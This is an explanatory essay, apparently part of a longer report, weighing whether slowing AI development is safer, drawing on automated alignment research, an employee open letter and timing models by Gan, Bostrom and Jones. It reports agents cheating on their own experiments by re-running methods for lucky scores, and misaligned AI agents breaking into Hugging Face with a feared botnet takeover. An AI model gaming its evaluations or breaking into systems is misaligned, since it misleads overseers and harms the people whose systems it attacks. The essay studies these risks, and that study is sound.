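In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* asked whether AI models could speed up alignment research as they were already speeding up the development of their successors. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, who worked through an Anthropic fellowship programme, published a more ambitious study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They assigned Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests.

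For each fault, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received the model's scores on several tests. It then tried again, and could see what the other agents had learned. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement each method achieved. For example, if training raises a model's honesty score from 60% to 90%, the model has gained 30 of a possible 40 points, or 75% of the possible improvement.

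The agents found methods that worked for all ten faults, including on a test they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in technical AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, it closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the humans, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150.

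The contest was unfair to the humans, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans couldn't test an idea and improve it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck. The study shows that AI can search cheaply through many methods, but not that an agent is a better researcher than a person with the same chips and 48 hours.

The repairs may also have degraded the models' capabilities, although Anthropic wrote in its summary that they did not. The models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them. These methods still passed the study's check because it was too imprecise to catch losses of that size reliably.

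A bigger limit is that researchers already had good tests for all ten faults. An agent can't improve its score on a fault that nobody knows how to measure, and the most worrying faults may be of that kind. After its models' break-ins, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment that severe. Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of the August study's 1,601 attempts, mostly by re-running the same method in the hope of a lucky score. None of the 39 became a reported result, but a more capable agent might hide its cheating better.

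In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of its behaviour, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This test is closer to what a lab would need, since a weaker model was training a stronger one. But the early version had already had some alignment training, so the score isn't due to Sonnet's training alone.

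These results support a higher *p*, at least for faults that are easy to test. But the same models also speed up capabilities research, which raises *k*. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could therefore fall behind, because the hardest faults may appear only after an AI has worked for days, while capability gains are easier to measure. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research, safety researchers are no better off than before.

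### Can staff change a lab from inside?

Many safety-minded people join a lab hoping to make it more careful, and some hope to influence its competitors too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that many recruits chose the company because of a responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done this, he claims, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

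This is believable, given how hard labs compete for researchers. But Amodei doesn't say which practices spread or which companies adopted them, so nobody can check how much changed. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits really want.

Employees can force a lab to change course. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the 770 or so staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. But they weren't asking for more caution, and many were about to sell shares in a deal that the crisis put at risk.

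Safety staff at OpenAI had less success. In July 2023 the company promised a new alignment team a fifth of the compute it had secured so far. In May 2024 the team's two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, said the team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and he moved to Anthropic. OpenAI lost a well-known researcher when he left, as Amodei's theory requires, but it had already neglected the team while he was there.

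### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated research might make AI advance faster than people could understand or control, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes the policy expert Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of the signatories and said they didn't want a pause.

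By Trask's count, the signatories included 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The shares would be higher among researchers, because his staff totals include every employee listed on LinkedIn. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, and both companies endorsed the letter, so signing it did not mean defying management.

It also came a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the staff's influence is hard to isolate. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman saying that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The White House Accord, which followed two months later, set no limit on speed.

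Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction from AI, thought the letter played down the danger. He objected that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean hacking when many signatories meant the end of humanity. Mowshowitz, who quotes him, thought the vagueness was right because it let people with different fears sign without agreeing on when a slowdown should begin.

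A year before the letter, Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he rejected the idea that AI companies all wish they could slow down and race only because the others do. He thought too many of them either didn't believe in the risks or didn't mind them. The letter counts against this view, because it showed that several of the people in charge wanted at least the option of a joint slowdown. But he may still be right about most people in the industry, since some 96% of the staff at those three labs didn't sign.

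### Do safety-minded recruits also help labs race?

A lab with a good reputation for safety can hire people who would refuse to work for a reckless one, and many of those hires will make its models more capable. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that Anthropic can pull other companies towards good practices more strongly when it leads, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example leads others to copy its safety practices, which he considers far from good enough, and also to race towards superintelligence.

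Even safety research can help a lab compete. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, published a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. OpenAI later used a version of this method to make ChatGPT, because a model that does what people ask is both safer and easier to sell.

Karnofsky still wants safety-minded staff to stay, because he expects less careful people to take over much of the work if they leave. Those who left would also lose the chance to develop cheap safety measures that other companies might copy, or to study the most powerful models before anyone else can.

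His argument is strongest for jobs that a lab could easily fill with someone else, because the safety-minded employee then adds little to the lab's speed and may add some caution. It is weaker for the best researchers. A company that will pay $100 million for one person must think the next candidate is much worse, so a worried expert who turns the job down might slow the company a little.

The work people do at AI companies also matters. Someone who tests models for hidden faults adds less to the race than someone who joins to be a good influence but spends every day making training more efficient. When Geoff Penington of OpenAI signed the July letter, he wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now half wished they were harder to find.

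## Is it safer for powerful AI to arrive later?

People who object to acceleration usually believe that powerful AI will be safer if it comes later. Some who take the danger just as seriously think the opposite. They fear that during a delay, chips would accumulate and less careful developers would catch up, while the world stayed exposed to pandemics and nuclear war. Which side is right depends on what makes AI dangerous and when the extra time comes.

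### What would people do with more time?

Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, made an early case for delay in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022), published three weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Many people who feared that someone would build a machine capable of destroying humanity were trying to build a safe version first. Grace suggested that they could also try to stop anyone from building the dangerous machine, at least while nobody knew how dangerous it was. She pointed out that people had held back other valuable technologies, such as human cloning and nuclear power.

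The main complaint in *Let's think about slowing down AI* is that people worried about AI had dismissed the idea without trying it. In his notes on the paper, Matuschak highlights its point that researchers who were prepared to attempt something as hard as building a godlike machine gave up on slowing AI at the first political obstacle.

A year of restraint achieves little, though, if nobody makes progress on safety research or on better ways of judging how risky a system is. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, treats restraint as one of three things that make AI development safer, alongside these two. His *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* considers restraint in its own right.

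In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) used the same point to explain why he had changed his mind. He wrote that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called the models of 2026 an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. He thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment.

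He proposed four uses for the time, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists:

- "Operational excellence", or running the company's training and safeguards without mistakes. Amodei blamed Anthropic's own incidents partly on faulty training environments that the company had failed to filter out, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).
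- Alignment research.
- Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Amodei admitted that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of it.
- Testing and evaluation before models go into use.

He also wanted time for the public to debate how to use the technology.

Amodei is probably right that a slowdown would do more good now than in 2023, and Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, had said something similar in 2025. But saying that a slowdown in 2023 made "little sense" goes too far. Researchers developed the training method behind ChatGPT in 2017, on much weaker systems. Security and legislation also take years, and work on them didn't have to wait for stronger models. A pause in 2023 would have cut Anthropic's growth greatly, so Amodei, as its chief executive, has an interest in believing that a pause then would have been useless.

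### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

Gan, whose model of racing labs appeared earlier, separates two sources of danger. State hazard is the danger of having a risky system in use, and it builds up over time. For example, a model that might escape human control has another chance to do so each month it runs. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties, and it builds up with each gain in capability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he compared step risks to crossing a minefield, in which a person is in danger only when moving.

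Gan combines the two in a formula:

danger per month = (*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the state hazard, *k* is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and speed is how much capability grows in a month. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which lowers both hazards at every later level of capability. With Gan's figures, a month of safety research cuts the later danger by about 8%, and a year cuts it by about 64%.

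Stopping for a month therefore exposes the world to the current system for another month, but lets researchers remove 8% of the danger still ahead. Suppose the current system carries a 1% risk of catastrophe per month and the remaining steps carry about 20% in total. Waiting a month then adds 1 percentage point of risk and removes about 1.6, so it makes the world safer. If the remaining steps carry only 10%, waiting removes only about 0.8 points and makes the world less safe.

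Gan gives a special case in which slowing down always adds danger. The state hazard is the same at every level of capability, there is no step hazard, and safety knowledge grows at a steady rate however fast capability advances. The danger in each month then depends only on the date, so a slower lab faces the same months as a faster lab, plus extra ones at the end. For example, if the danger starts at 2% a month and the critical period lasts 18 months, a nineteenth month adds about 0.4 percentage points. Delay also adds danger throughout Gan's main model if researchers learn nothing about safety as time passes.

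The special case shows that delay isn't automatically safer, but it describes AI poorly. A chatbot that can barely plan is much less dangerous than a system that outperforms every human scientist, so the state hazard should rise with capability. If developers go slowly, they postpone the most dangerous systems until researchers know more.

The argument for getting through the danger quickly also depends on the danger ending. Gan counts the danger only until AI surpasses human scientists in every field, because he assumes that an AI still under control at that point could help align its successors. If each new generation of AI brought new danger instead, hurrying would only bring the next danger closer. In his baseline, state and step hazard contribute equally to the total, but he chose that split himself and nobody has measured it.

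### Should developers slow down now or save the time for later?

Safety researchers may need strong models to do useful work. If so, reaching such models sooner lets them start earlier, and any delay should come as late as is safe, when there is most to learn. Strong models can also do some of the research themselves, as Anthropic's automated researchers did when they fixed known faults in small models. Amodei's comparison with bacteria is a version of this argument.

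The best reply is that researchers need time with a strong model, and they won't get it if a stronger one replaces that model within months. So the argument supports getting to useful models and then slowing down, and someone who accepted it in 2023 could consistently ask for a slowdown in 2026.

Saving all the delay for the most dangerous stage is also risky. In Gan's model, if development runs at full speed, capability takes about 15 of the critical period's 18 months to reach its halfway point. The second half takes only about three months, and three-quarters of the danger falls in that time. A lab that waited for unmistakable signs of trouble might have very little time to respond.

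The timing of a pause also matters in his formulas. He chose the rate of learning so that a year's pause at the start of the critical period would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The same pause at the halfway point of capability would cut it only to about 67%, because by then the world has already been through a quarter of the danger, and the models that stay in use during the pause carry a risk of about 5% a month at first. Even if the lab switched those models off for the whole year, the chance would be about 51%.

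The later pause looks better if researchers learn more from stronger models. In the same calculation, they would have to learn about four times as fast at the halfway point as at the start for the two pauses to be equally good. They might, since a model close to the dangerous kind shows faults that a weaker one doesn't have. But the best time to slow down is probably when models are strong enough to learn from and still weak enough to run safely.

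Amodei thinks that time has come. In September he estimated that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In November he called the present the "most treacherous stretch of the journey". He still opposes a pause and mainly wants to stop AI from building its own successors without human involvement or understanding.

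His proposals would gain less time than they may seem to. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has estimated how much each would delay later AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median estimates, which he calls highly uncertain:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop its successors | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
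| Wait of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying voluntarily | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two milestones |
| Six-week delay to one model's first stage of training | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

The estimates for the two waiting periods assume that developers repeat the wait with every improved model. The six-week delay happens only once, and Anthropic's other research continues during it. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates that delay, but his figure is still far below the six weeks that Amodei called "substantial".

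Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about how much time is enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, because he doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. If he is right, one or two extra years wouldn't solve the problem, but they would still be worth having as long as nobody treated them as proof that the next step was safe.

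### Would compute pile up during a delay?

The most common safety argument against a pause is hardware overhang. Karnofsky gave a version of it in a footnote to his Cold Takes essay. If someone developed extremely powerful AI tomorrow, the available computers could only run a limited number of copies. If someone developed it in 50 years, many people might easily be able to run many copies, and events could move much faster.

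Jeffrey Heninger examined the argument in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*. He imagined a worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities that lasted five years and then ended completely. Chips would keep improving during the ban, so developers could train much larger models as soon as it ended, and capability might jump. Heninger wrote that safety researchers would have less time with each new model during the catch-up, and that society might lag behind for a while. He conceded that if people knew such a catch-up would follow, it might be better to forgo a pause and hope that a shortage of compute kept progress smooth.

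Heninger then looked for precedents in technologies that depend on one very important input, as vehicles depend on engines. He wanted cases where the input had improved while the technology stood still, and the technology had then progressed rapidly. He concluded that there were none, but allowed for two partial exceptions. Land speed records showed something like an overhang, but it didn't last, and people had never put much effort into breaking the records. The US navy may have grown in a similar way between the world wars, although the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation.

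The search makes overhang look less likely but doesn't rule it out. People rarely stop developing a technology while still improving its main input, so few cases could have shown the effect. AI software also differs from ships and engines, because a developer with a better program can run it on existing chips the same day.

The size of an overhang depends on whether people keep buying chips during the pause. Suppose that chips give 40% more computing per dollar each year and that developers' spending on them stays flat for Heninger's five years. Developers could then train models with about 5.4 times as much compute. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so this jump would equal only a little more than one year's usual growth. About four years of the five-year delay would remain. If developers kept increasing their spending throughout the pause, the jump could be far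 larger.

Gan's model shows a milder version of the same effect. If a lab halves the share of its compute that goes to capabilities research, from 50% to 25%, the critical period grows only from 18 months to 22.1. Research has diminishing returns, so in his model half the compute still gives about 71% of the speed. That would stretch the 18 months to about 25.5 if the lab's total compute stayed fixed. But compute doubles every six months, so a lab that slows down has more of it at each later stage and makes up some of the lost time.

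Fast catch-up weakens the effect of a slowdown, but it doesn't make AI more dangerous in Gan's model, because step hazard depends on how much capability grows. A given gain carries the same step hazard whether it takes a day or a year, apart from the effect of what researchers learn in the meantime. People who fear an overhang think sudden gains are worse because nobody can study the stages in between. If they are right, Gan's model understates the danger of fast catch-up.

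Chips are scarce in late 2026, so labs have little idle compute that faster development could use up. Progress is already limited by compute, which is the condition Heninger hoped would keep it smooth.

An overhang could still build up during a slowdown, because labs use much of their compute to serve customers. Under a ban on training stronger models, labs would keep serving customers and use the revenue to buy more chips. When the ban ended, they could move those chips to research within days. Governments could prevent this by lifting the ban gradually, or by limiting compute as well as training. Lifland's group favours limits on the compute that labs use for AI research, though labs could still move chips from serving customers to research if a government lifted the limits suddenly.

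The overhang argument is also a weak defence of hype. It supports using existing chips sooner, whereas hype raises money to buy more. Because of the investment boom, a sudden breakthrough could now run on far more computers than in 2023.

### Does an early start keep progress gradual?

OpenAI gave a more positive reason for speed in its February 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The statement distinguished how soon AGI would arrive from how quickly it would then lead to much more powerful systems. Many at the company thought the safest combination was an early arrival followed by slow growth. They expected an early arrival to leave less of a compute overhang and make coordination easier, and slow growth to give people time to adapt and to learn from experience how to solve safety problems.

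An early start doesn't necessarily make the most dangerous systems arrive sooner, so someone can favor one without wanting less time to prepare. Suppose one world starts in 2023 and takes ten years to reach transformative AI, while another starts in 2030 and takes two. The first world gets there in 2033, a year after the second, and has had eight more years of practice with weaker systems.

Events since 2023 partly support this. AI agents broke into Hugging Face while they were still too weak to do great damage. Amodei noted that nobody was hurt and the economic cost was minimal, yet the incident helped persuade him to call for a slowdown. If labs had kept AI secret until it was much stronger, the first such incident might have been a catastrophe.

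But OpenAI's argument depends on growth staying slow, and starting early doesn't guarantee that. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic suggests that growth is already getting faster. In Gan's model, progress speeds up towards the end because better models make research more productive, even without a stockpile of unused chips. Progress could therefore be slow for the first few years and still become very fast in the final one.

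Investment also works against slow growth in AI capabilities. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of avoiding an overhang. OpenAI can reply that it uses its compute as soon as it gets it. This answers the worry about a stockpile, but capabilities will grow slowly only if compute does too.

Governments or labs could also act directly to keep progress gradual. OpenAI's own statement said that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models. If they can reach such an agreement, progress can be gradual without a rush at the start. Otherwise, an early start may be the only way to get some practice with weak systems, which strengthens the case for it.

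### What if the careful developers lose their lead?

Earlier arrival could also be safer if the companies or countries that lead today are more careful than those that would lead later. Someone who trusts American labs more than Chinese ones, for example, may want powerful AI to arrive while the American labs are still ahead.

A developer that is a year ahead of its rivals can pause for almost a year at a dangerous stage without falling behind. So this argument doesn't always favour moving fast right up to the end, since a careful leader would want to use the lead for safety work before finishing. Using it all too early would be a mistake, but so would finishing with most of it unused.

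Hype does little to create such a lead, because rival labs raise money from the same excitement and foreign developers can learn from what American companies release.

Amodei wants to protect the American lead by holding others back. According to The Indian Express, he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and stronger protection against theft of AI models. If these measures work, American labs can slow down without being overtaken, which weakens the case for hurrying. He also wants the United States and other democracies to seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Infobae reports that he thought one such agreement, a limit on how fast AI improves itself, was only just possible, and compared it to the treaties that limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles.

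Lifland puts much more weight on a deal. He thinks the years needed to make AI safe far exceed the American lead, so no slowdown by the United States alone could be long enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then only as fast as was needed to avoid losing. The drawback is that negotiating would use up part of the American lead.

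In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if China has to advance the frontier itself instead of following others. He also wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. The answer would show whether Amodei's real objection is the difficulty of getting China to join, or whether he sees enough benefit in AI, and is confident enough of building it safely, to reject even a worldwide pause.

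Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, argued that the winner of a race to build AI may be the AI itself, unlike in an ordinary arms race, where one side can pull ahead and win. Which country builds powerful AI first hardly matters if neither can control it. It matters a great deal if only one can, or if the main danger is a government that uses obedient AI for oppression. So the argument for keeping a lead is stronger for people who fear misuse than for people who fear that nobody can control powerful AI.

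### Could AI remove other dangers?

Powerful AI might also protect humanity from other catastrophes, for example by designing vaccines quickly enough to stop a pandemic. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best defences against AI that someone has built carelessly or used maliciously. Delaying powerful AI would then leave people exposed to those dangers for longer.

The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner developed a general version of this argument in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They studied how the speed of technological progress affects the chance that humanity ever suffers an existential catastrophe, one that ends civilisation or permanently ruins its future. Faster progress can raise the risk for a while, but they gave two reasons why it often lowers the overall risk. Civilisation spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. It also becomes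 rich sooner, and richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety, because an extra purchase matters less to them and they have a better future to protect. The risk could therefore rise at first and then fall, like pollution in some countries as they grew richer.

The first reason concerns state hazard. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of destroying itself in each year that it has nuclear weapons but no reliable defence, reaching that defence ten years earlier removes about 1 percentage point of risk. The reasoning works less well for step hazard, since making a dangerous invention sooner doesn't avoid the danger of making it. The second reason holds only if somebody spends the new wealth on safety, which labs racing for a prize may not do.

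The danger from AI seems to matter more than the other dangers it might remove, based on rough figures. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord guessed that humanity had a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within a century, and put the chance from AI at one in ten. That leaves about 6.7 percentage points for everything else, or roughly 0.07 points a year. If AI would remove all of the other dangers at once, delaying it by a year would add about 0.07 points of risk. The delay would still lower the total risk if the extra year reduced the risk from AI from 10% to 9.9%.

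Ord's numbers are guesses, and the comparison probably exaggerates the harm of delay. AI won't remove every other danger, and for a time it may make some of them worse, for instance by helping people create biological weapons. But the case for delay is weaker if AI is much safer than Ord thinks. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is only one in a thousand, a year of preparation would have to remove most of that risk to make up for another year of exposure to the other dangers.

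## What would be lost if AI's benefits came later?

Even if delay makes AI safer, some people will die before they can benefit from it. About 62 million people die each year, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that most of them die of age-related and other medical problems. If AI led to cures for these, or slowed ageing itself, each year of delay would mean many more deaths.

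Amodei argues that delaying AI's benefits would harm people, even while asking for a slowdown. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure just a few years later. A cure delayed for the sake of safety would come too late for patients like him.

The same reasoning applies to poverty. Incomes double in 35 years at 2% annual growth, but in about seven years at 10%, which some people think AI could make possible. If poor countries grew that fast, many parents could have a standard of living that would otherwise come only in their children's lifetime.

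### Why Bostrom first favoured safety over speed

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an extreme version of the argument for speed. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, so the later humanity settles space, the more of that energy it loses. If every star in our local supercluster of galaxies could support 10 billion people, each second of delay would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run simulated minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

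Bostrom nonetheless concluded that a utilitarian, someone who wants as much total wellbeing as possible, should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could delay the settlement of space only by years or decades. Since 1% of even one billion years is 10 million years, a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of extinction would be worth a delay of over 10 million years for a utilitarian.

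He allowed one exception, for anyone who cares only about people who exist now or who will exist whatever we do. Such a person has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that people die of old age before the benefits arrive, so speed could matter as much as safety.

### How much safety would make up for a year's delay?

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If AI would prevent all of those deaths, and extinction would kill all 8 billion people, then delaying AI by a year saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9%. By the same reasoning, hype that brought AI forward by five months would do net harm if it raised that chance by more than about 0.3 percentage points.

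The answer changes a great deal with what you count:

| Assumption | Fall in extinction risk that matches a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death | 0.75 points |
| AI would prevent one death in ten | 0.075 points |
| Each person saved gains 10 years, and extinction costs 40 years a person | 0.19 points |
| AI would let everyone who survives live equally long, however old they are now | 0.75 points |
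| Extinction would also prevent 72 billion future lives | 0.075 points |
| Bostrom's 2003 estimate of the future | 0.0000001 points |

The third row is lower because most people who die in a given year are old and would not have lived much longer even if cured. If AI could restore their youth, they would lose as much by dying as a child would, and the figure would return to 0.75.

If slow drug trials mean a cure takes ten years to reach patients after a breakthrough, delaying the breakthrough by a year still delays the cure by a year, and people die in that time whom it would have saved. But a cure that ordinary medicine would soon have found anyway shouldn't count as a benefit of AI.

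A year's delay must also lower the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points to make up for the lost time. That means removing 7.5% of the danger if the chance is 10%, or three-quarters of it if the chance is 1%. If the chance is below 0.75%, even removing all the danger would not justify the delay. If a year removed 64% of the danger, as in Gan's model, the delay would be worthwhile at any remaining risk above roughly 1.2%. If it removed only 1% of the danger, the risk would have to be above 75%.

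### Superintelligence as risky surgery

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only people alive today. He compares superintelligence to surgery for a fatal heart condition. The surgery might kill the patient, but without it the patient will die of the disease.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence reduced everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching therefore raises average life expectancy if

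(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

These limits show when average life expectancy rises, but a gamble can raise the average and still be unacceptable. At a 96% risk, the average rises from 40 years to 56, even though everyone almost certainly dies at once. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and in later models he gives less weight to extra years in an already long life.

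He then asks how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waits when all years of life count equally:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
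| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

If research is very slow, waiting achieves little. If it is very fast, a short wait is enough. The longest waits come in between.

The short waits depend heavily on Bostrom's simplifying assumption of a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year, which he derives from an average of 40 years of remaining life. The real rate is about 0.75%, because much of the world's population is young. In his model, about 200 million people die in the first year of waiting, compared with about 60 million in reality.

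This matters because his model implies a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk falls to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which research shrinks the risk. With his figures and a 10% yearly fall in risk, the threshold is about 19%, and a starting risk of 20% would fall to that level in eight months. With the real death rate, the threshold is about 6%, and a starting risk of 20% would take about 11 years to reach it. In practice the wait would be slightly shorter, because the death rate among people alive today would rise as they aged. With a starting risk of 5%, launching immediately is still best under the rule.

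The result also depends on other assumptions. If people value each later year 3% less than the one before, the eight-month wait grows to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, there is no wait. When Bostrom also assumes that extra years are worth less in a long life, the wait is about 13 months, and the launch still carries an 18% chance of killing everyone.

### Hurry first, then pause

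Bostrom's most direct argument for acceleration comes from a model in which safety research goes fastest once people have the finished system to study. He summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20%. Research reduces the risk by 10% a year until AGI is ready, then much faster for just over a year. The developers' best choice is to pause for about four months before launch. But if they can also speed up the earlier work, they should reach AGI as soon as possible and then pause for 1.3 years, which would still let them launch 3.7 years earlier.

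This advice fails if nobody pauses at the end. The race models suggest that a lab that hurried to keep up with its rivals would find it hard to stop just before the finish. Bostrom also warns that governments might exempt military projects from a pause, or turn a temporary pause into a permanent ban. He says his calculations alone don't imply any particular policy.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. An early launch would suit the old and the sick, and also the poor, who have less to lose from a gamble and more to gain. Giving extra weight to whoever is worst off therefore favours speed. But someone who thinks that reaching about seventy matters far more than living beyond it would favour delay, because an early launch puts the young at risk of not reaching that age. Bostrom rejects this view because much of the hardship of old age comes from illness, which superintelligence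 might remove.

### How much risk is extra wealth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked what chance of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. His answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which he measures with a number called *γ*. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if *γ* is 1, a quarter as much if *γ* is 2, and an eighth as much if *γ* is 3.

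In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year people use it. In this model, people should keep using AI until a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. For an average American, a year of life is now worth about 6 times yearly consumption (around $250,000 compared with around $40,000). This ratio rises as people get richer, because each extra dollar matters less to them.

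If *γ* is 1, it rises so slowly that people should use AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. If *γ* is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction over that time. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, they shouldn't start using AI at either value of *γ*.

In his second model, people face the whole risk once, when they adopt AI. The table shows the largest chance of extinction they should accept.

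| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because consumption can improve people's lives only up to a limit. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because people value the extra years in the same way as the years they would lose to extinction. In his model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

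Jones's figures also show how much a one-year delay would have to reduce risk to make up for the lost wealth alone. When *γ* is 2, he puts an average American's wellbeing at 6 on a scale where unlimited wealth reaches 7, so a year without that wealth means losing 1 unit. With his discounting, the whole future after success is worth 50 years at 7, or 350 units, so the delay breaks even if it lowers risk by about 0.3 percentage points. For someone living on $10,000 a year, whose wellbeing is 3, it would have to lower risk by about 1.1 points. But she loses that much only if AI's wealth would have reached her.

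Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it, and notes that it may be best to wait while the risk can still fall. Tom Houlden added the option of waiting in a follow-up, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. After he corrected an error in his code in August 2025, a pause was best in some cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. The many people who think extinction is worse should accept less risk than Jones's tables suggest.

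### Why a better technology might deserve slower adoption

People can also learn during a delay how dangerous a technology is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose industries can switch to a new technology that might later prove seriously harmful. Some industries would then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that the technology is harmful. If that chance starts at 20%, and any harm would become apparent at a rate of 10% a year, the chance falls to about 8% after ten years without a disaster.

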